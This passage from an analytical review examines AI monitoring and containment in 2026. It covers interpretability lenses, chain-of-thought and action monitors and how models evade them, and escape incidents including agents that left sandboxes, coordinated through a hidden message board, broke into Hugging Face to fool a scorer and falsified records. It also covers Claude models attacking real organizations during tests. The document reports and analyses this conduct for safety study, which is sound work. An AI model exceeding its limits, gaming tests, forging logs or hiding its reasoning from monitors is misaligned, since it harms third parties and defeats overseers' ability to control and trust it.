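A model can also reason without writing anything down, and researchers can now read some of that reasoning. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) applies a method called the Jacobian lens to Anthropic's models. At each layer, the model's current state is a long list of numbers. The lens estimates which words that state makes the model more likely to produce, immediately or later.

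1. The researchers calculate how a tiny change in h would alter the network's final layer, at the current point in the text and at every later point. The resulting table of effects is called a Jacobian.
2. They average these tables over many positions in 1,000 samples of text. Averaging removes effects peculiar to one passage and leaves a general table, J, for that layer.
3. They multiply h by J and apply the model's usual last step, which scores every token in its vocabulary. In symbols, lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h)). Here norm rescales the numbers, W converts them into scores, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

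The highest-scoring words describe what the model is ready to talk about. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote out the count while the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the instructions nor the reply.

The lens also picked up intentions when Gurnee and colleagues examined a model with a trained tendency to write malicious code. They found "secretly" and "trick" in its internal activity. In some safety tests they found "fake" and "fictional", which are signs of evaluation awareness. Suppressing that activity sometimes exposed bad behavior.

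This comes close to the semantic tripwire that seemed out of reach in 2017, but a list of words can't yet serve as an alarm. "Trick" presumably also turns up when a model reads a children's book about magic, and a detector that went off each time would soon have the false-alarm problem. Gurnee and colleagues call the lens imperfect. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its results from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. Anthropic adds that the activity the lens reads plays no part in most of what a model does, such as recalling simple facts. The lens might therefore also miss a bad habit that needs no deliberate reasoning.

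### Watching a sequence of actions

Monitors can also examine an agent's actions. Many safety controls check one action at a time, which works poorly for an agent that runs for days. For example, an agent that is allowed to read a private file and to post on a public website can publish the file without taking any forbidden step.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes this problem in a model that was built to work unattended for very long periods and had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside its limits. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behavior, but the company noticed it during limited internal use and paused access.

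OpenAI then made new tests from the incidents and trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the model continue after a false alarm.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and that everything they missed was low in severity. It then restored limited access. By the time of the July account, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention.

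This evidence is encouraging but limited, because OpenAI gives no detection rate and judged the severity itself, and the replays could not reproduce the original runs exactly. In one of the "low-severity" cases, the model issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out before it took effect, so the outcome was mild partly by luck.

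OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has been adjusting it to reduce unnecessary interruptions. The user who decides whether to resume wants the work finished and may stop looking closely after many false alarms, a difficulty Babcock and colleagues would have recognized.

### When nobody is sure

OpenAI gave this decision to other people when it expanded monitoring of its training and testing. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which use more computing to examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four automated layers before the human response. As in the second check, the methods that need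 the most computing examine only a small share of the activity. Even so, OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers.

If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They are therefore expected to pause it even if they are unsure, which seems a good defense against the habit of dismissing alarms. But the company also allows itself up to 30 minutes to issue the alert, so an hour may pass before the activity is paused, and an agent that acts every ten seconds could take 360 actions by then.

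Under guidelines that OpenAI published in September, a training run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, according to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity of agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July. Hugging Face is a company that hosts AI models. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the new system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. But the developers knew about that attack when they built the system, so a different attack would be a harder test.

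### Keeping the alarm out of training

The old requirement that an AI be unable to read its tripwires is now fairly easy to meet, because a monitor can run as a separate program on a computer the model can't access. But during training, a model can still adapt to a monitor it has never read.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, an automated grader scores the results, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. Suppose a model can cheat on a programming task in a way the grader can't detect from the finished program. The grader gives 1 point for a program that seems to work, but 0 if it reads a plan to cheat.

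| What the model does | Score if the grader reads the reasoning | Score if it reads only the program |
|---|---|---|
| Cheats and writes down the plan | 0 | 1 |
| Cheats without writing down the plan | 1 | 1 |

In the middle column, training rewards the model for not mentioning that it cheats, so it may cheat as often as before while leaving the monitor no evidence to find. In the last column, the model gains nothing by hiding its plan.

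OpenAI has been developing its training rules in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, and says it hides the chain of thought from its automated graders. The monitor can still read the reasoning and raise an alarm, but the score doesn't depend on what the reasoning contains. The drawback is that a cheat that fools the grader earns full marks, so developers have to find and fix the flawed task.

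Korbak and colleagues point out that training a model's answers to look good may also make its reasoning look good, because the same weights produce both. Developers who fix only the flaws that the monitor exposes may also, over many training runs, favor models whose cheating doesn't show in their written reasoning. Their paper leaves open whether grading the reasoning is sometimes worthwhile, since it might improve a model's behavior more than it harms monitoring.

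Hiding the reasoning from graders therefore only partly meets the old demand. It removes a direct incentive to evade the alarm, but it can't keep the alarm's existence secret from a model trained on text about monitoring.

### Harder to monitor

In December 2025, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* said that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than watching only its actions and outputs. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that models have difficulty controlling their reasoning, which is another reason for confidence in monitoring it.

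OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking reasoning. Astra drew fewer flags for misbehavior than Sol, but a model that misbehaves less and hides it better could still be more dangerous if its rare failures are serious.

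The decline may well continue. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Pachocki and colleagues, 2026) studied how well models reason without writing and how well they control what they write. The first ability weakens the argument that a model must think out loud, and the second weakens its natural tendency to do so. Models that predict text better, and some with altered architectures, reasoned better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor this way.

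Astra reportedly uses one such design, a looped Transformer, which sends information through the same layers several times before writing anything. In the earlier example, four passes through 100 layers would allow 400 steps at a time, so the 1,000-step calculation would need two written handovers instead of nine. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the idea further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

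Even legible reasoning can mislead the monitor. In a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute that Exame describes, GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records in which GPT-6 Astra had broken a rule. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI's system card doesn't explain the difference or give the number of records, so the result may not hold elsewhere. The monitor may have missed more because related models share blind spots, or because a plausible explanation makes a bad action look acceptable. A developer could run one monitor with the reasoning and one without it, and act if either raises an alarm. That would avoid the extra misses, but the developer would get false alarms from both monitors.

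Developers still use technical tripwires as part of ordinary security and have revived semantic tripwires, which were only an idea in 2017. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November 2026 the company was monitoring all internal deployments that use tools and no longer thought it should rely on sandboxing alone. Most of the evidence that these alarms work comes from OpenAI's own replays and incident reports. The company's findings about Astra are also the main reason to doubt that reading the chain of thought will remain enough.

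## What counts as an escape, and the cases of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of their sandboxes and broke into another company. Nobody disputes that this was an escape, but some other 2026 cases are harder to classify. After the incident, OpenAI lost confidence that sandboxing alone was enough.

In his 2012 paper, Yampolskiy counts an AI as having escaped if it breaches its confinement protocol, which forbids any unauthorized exchange of information with the outside. The definition does not depend on what the AI intended or how hard it had to work to get out.

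An AI can escape from its sandbox without escaping from containment as a whole, so it helps to say which kind of escape is meant. On July 9, an OpenAI agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but the network controls blocked it. At that point it had escaped from the sandbox but had exchanged nothing with the outside world. It soon got past the network controls as well.

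Suppose a tester means to disconnect a machine but forgets. An AI that uses the connection hasn't broken through anything, but nobody authorized the exchange, so by Yampolskiy's definition it has escaped. Calling this an escape seems right when judging whether the container worked, but the label is a poor guide to what the AI would have done behind a working barrier.

The definition has the opposite problem when testers deliberately give an AI internet access. If the AI then bothers strangers online, it may not have breached any protocol, because the testers authorized the connection and may never have said what it was for.

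An AI may also attack a real target that it believes is part of the exercise. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom had warned that an AI that wrongly thinks its world is simulated can do real damage. Such an attack is still an escape under the definition, but it calls for a different remedy, because even a model that would never knowingly attack a stranger can make this mistake. Only a closed connection reliably prevents it.

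### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The July break-in resulted from ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To prove it succeeded, the model must retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards off to measure the most its models could do.

The sandboxes had no direct internet connection. The agents could, however, get software from a package service that OpenAI hosted, and that service was connected to the internet. Many tests and training runs used the same copy of the service and the same login. OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give these dates:

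- May 12: During a training run, an agent left a note in the package service asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and left their own, which gave them a message board.
- May 26: Agents reached the internet through the service. Around that time, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.
- June 27: A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
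- July 4: The agents used the service so heavily that it failed. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the messages, and stopped giving new runs the shared login. Cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7.
- July 8: Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board.
- July 11 to 13: Agents broke into Hugging Face, ran their own commands on 41 production servers and copied four private code repositories.
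- July 19: An alert about unusual activity on OpenAI's own systems led investigators to the agents. They made the connection to Hugging Face the next day.

OpenAI therefore took nine days to learn that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, 55 days after they first accessed the internet. Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner. It disclosed the attack on July 16 and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

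Several of the measures that Babcock and colleagues had recommended were missing or failed. The tests were not isolated from one another, because they shared the package service. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but did not run them on these tests. The network block depended on the package service and failed when that service did.

The most avoidable failure was in how people responded to the warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs that the company missed or failed to act on. The June 27 alarm worked, and the people who answered it understood much of what they saw. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand what the message board meant, even though colleagues had seen it in May. The 2017 guidelines had suggested testing supervisors with drills, which might well have exposed this gap.

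The earlier leaks may also have trained the model to look for new ones. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the research model's training took place while the first message board was open. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs, it found that serious cases of unauthorized communication had risen sharply as training went on. Successful cheating earns reward, so a hole in a training sandbox can make a model more inclined to look for holes elsewhere. Testing containers in the style of 2016 were designed for an AI that was already built, so their design did not account for this.

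Afterwards, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym, removed the package service from its research sandboxes and put each sandbox in its own small virtual machine. It now applies two separate layers of network control to risky work, so that one broken service shouldn't be enough to reach the internet. By July 25 it had stopped all training and use of the research model, and it locked away the weights. It also rewrote its rules on who can stop a run and who must approve restarting it.

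In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release next. Its largest planned training run was still on hold when it published its account of the incident on August 26. The company describes the setback to its research as significant.

Some of the remedies aim to change what the models try to do. OpenAI is training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. It also found that the instructions and surrounding software it gives to customers could reduce attacks on infrastructure in ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. These results are preliminary, but they suggest part of the danger came from how OpenAI set up the test. Testers can't simply use the customer version, because they want to know what the model could do for someone who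 has removed the safeguards.

### Why the agents attacked

OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days at its offices examining the agents' behavior (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrusted AI. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and a copy of the message board.

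OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them, all supposedly isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. Their instructions were to attack a program through one particular flaw, and ExploitGym estimates that this is impossible for 30 to 40% of the programs. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.

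Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flags without attacking anything, and they could have submitted them for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that an automated scorer would check their transcripts to see how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI had never set up that check, but the agents spent days trying to fool it and broke into Hugging Face largely to find out how it worked.

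Wijk and colleagues had AI agents classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
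| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI puts more weight on the search for answers, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 60% of these agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records, though they admit the two are often hard to tell apart. On either account, the agents were trying to cheat on a test. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped investigate, reached a similar view, telling Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

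The agents knew they were exceeding their task. Many wrote that Hugging Face was out of bounds but went on anyway, often because their task was impossible and other agents were doing the same. Of 533 agents that had been on the message board for some hours before the attack, over 90% took part. A few refused. Three to six considered alerting a person, but none did.

The agents also gave one another permission. One wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first took this as authorization and continued. Here agents overcame each other's hesitation with no guard present, whereas early authors had worried about an AI talking its guard into opening the box. Agents could also restrain one another. When one proposed emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, another vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the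 first obeyed.

There is reason for some caution about these findings. The transcripts were far too long for the three researchers to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies from the model but could not rule them out. OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered and could remove confidential material from the report, although the researchers say it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

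The two investigations' findings on falsified records are hard to reconcile. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, though all the examples were small and obvious trials. OpenAI states that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both could be true if the monitors use different records from the ones the researchers received, but neither report explains this. Protecting the logs was one of the six requirements of 2016, and the agents came closer to defeating that protection than OpenAI's account suggests.

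### Anthropic's three organizations

OpenAI disclosed its role on July 21, and Anthropic started searching its own records two days later. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest incidents happened in April, according to PBS.

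All three happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model breaks into a fictional computer system to find hidden data. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but GovTech reports that a misconfiguration in an outside company's testing environment had left a connection open. Anthropic found the cases only by reviewing about 141,000 test runs. Neither it nor the three organizations had noticed anything at the time, so the earliest case went undiscovered for about three months.

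The simplest measure in the literature, a closed network, was missing. A program that tried to reach an outside address before each test, and canceled the test if it succeeded, would probably have found the mistake. Telling the models that they were offline may even have made things worse, because a model told it can't reach the internet has good reason to treat whatever it does reach as part of the test.

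At least one model reasoned along these lines. CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* quotes Anthropic's explanation that Claude assumed its surroundings were simulated and its actions harmless. Later in the run, it realized that the machine it had broken into was not part of the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Its decision to stop is encouraging evidence about its disposition, but it came after the break-in.

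Anthropic attributed the incidents mainly to the misconfiguration and said the models had not deliberately tried to escape. It stopped its cybersecurity tests on July 23, the day its search began. In an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had also paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks.

### The UK institute's open connection

During the same week, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations in 10 of the 122 cybersecurity test runs that the UK AI Security Institute conducted between July 25 and 28. The institute later had to remove material left over from the tests from GitHub. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These counts don't show that Mythos 5 behaves worse, because they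 also depend on how many runs each model had.

AISI had given the agents internet access and deliberately disabled some safety filters. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI had not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. It is therefore doubtful that they escaped at all by Yampolskiy's definition, which shows how narrow the term is. Whether the connection was authorized hardly matters to the people the agents targeted.

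The institute noticed unusual data leaving its systems on July 28, within about three days of the first run. It caught the problem much faster than either company did, and it had looked in network traffic rather than in transcripts. It ended the tests and declared an incident. The institute was surprised by how serious the behavior was, and its report mentions possible signs of deception, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Clear instructions would have been a simple precaution, though the Hugging Face agents had them and went ahead anyway. A monitor that can block actions gives better protection because it works even when the agent disobeys.

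### A second pause at OpenAI

OpenAI's new controls did not prevent another breach. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past a restriction on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI stopped the run. By September 25, it had also announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models.

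The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites. Whichever incident mattered more, OpenAI's response had changed greatly since June. On June 27, its staff found agents on an unauthorized message board and let the run continue. In September, one agent's question to a chatbot, with no reported damage, contributed to a halt across the company's most advanced work. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards.

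The pause also went further than the restrictions on Astra in August, when work that met the new security requirements could continue.

### How well the old threat model fits

The 2017 guidelines address an AI that wants to get out, hides this from its makers and looks for a person or a flaw that will release it. The accounts of the 2026 cases describe nothing like that. The Anthropic incidents came from a misconfiguration. Testers at the UK institute had deliberately left the connection open. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents had access to shared resources and faced a test that many of them could not pass honestly.

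All three incidents occurred during tests of how well a model could break into computers, and that goal contributed to them. An agent in such a test already has the skills and the instruction to attack something, so it can cause an incident just by being wrong or careless about which systems it is meant to attack.

The 2016 story about Super Mario was a better prediction of the Hugging Face agents' behavior than the literature on hostile superintelligence was. The fictional AI left the game solely to get a higher score. The agents likewise attacked the scorer, the records and a third party's servers to get a passing mark.

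The cases fit the thesis of basic AI drives less well. The agents did seek resources, and some stopped working on their own tasks to collect login details and access that might be useful to the group. Self-preservation was much weaker. Agents volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own runs, and one told a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". However, ending one run leaves the model's weights untouched, so this isn't a good test of whether a model would resist being shut down for good.

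Concealment was also narrower than early writers on AI boxing feared. The agents worked hard to deceive an automated scorer and often tried to get around automatic security checks, but they rarely reasoned about hiding from people. An AI that wanted freedom might keep that out of its written reasoning, but these agents wrote down plans to cheat, forge records and break into a company, so it seems unlikely that they were carefully hiding a further motive.

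That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Hugging Face lost the same data it would have lost to an AI that hated being confined. The AI was only trying to do well on a task, and developers train every agent they sell to do that. Babcock and colleagues had defended the drives thesis as an upper bound on how difficult containment could be, and in 2026 barriers failed in cases much less difficult than that.

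The early authors also mostly imagined one AI facing its guards. The agents of July 2026 divided up work, passed on their notes before their runs ended and pooled their computing budgets. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some results that even a very long-lived single agent probably could not have. A container that can hold any one agent may therefore fail to hold several, even if all they share is a place to leave notes.

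The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack did not cover whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or which training runs led them to behave this way. METR says a full investigation should address both questions, according to The Decoder.

### How often containment fails

The published figures can't be used to calculate a general rate of escape. Anthropic found three incidents in about 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000, while the UK institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122, or about one in 12. The behavior of the models probably explains little of this almost 4,000-fold difference. All of the institute's agents had an open connection, while most of Anthropic's presumably did not.

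Calculating a useful escape rate would require a count of runs in which a capable agent had a reason and an opportunity to escape but did not, and no laboratory has published one. The 141,000 runs come closest, but a run with a closed connection and an easy task provides very little evidence about whether the container would hold if an agent tried to escape.

Most of what is known comes from the organizations whose containers failed, and they have reasons to play down their mistakes. Pinsent Masons mentions commentators who suspected instead a stunt to show off powerful products. That seems unlikely in the case of Hugging Face, which detected the break-in itself and reported a crime before it knew whose agents were responsible. Selective reporting is a more serious worry. Anthropic found its incidents by going back through its transcripts after a competitor's disclosure, and a laboratory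 that has never searched its own could truthfully report finding no incidents even if some had occurred.
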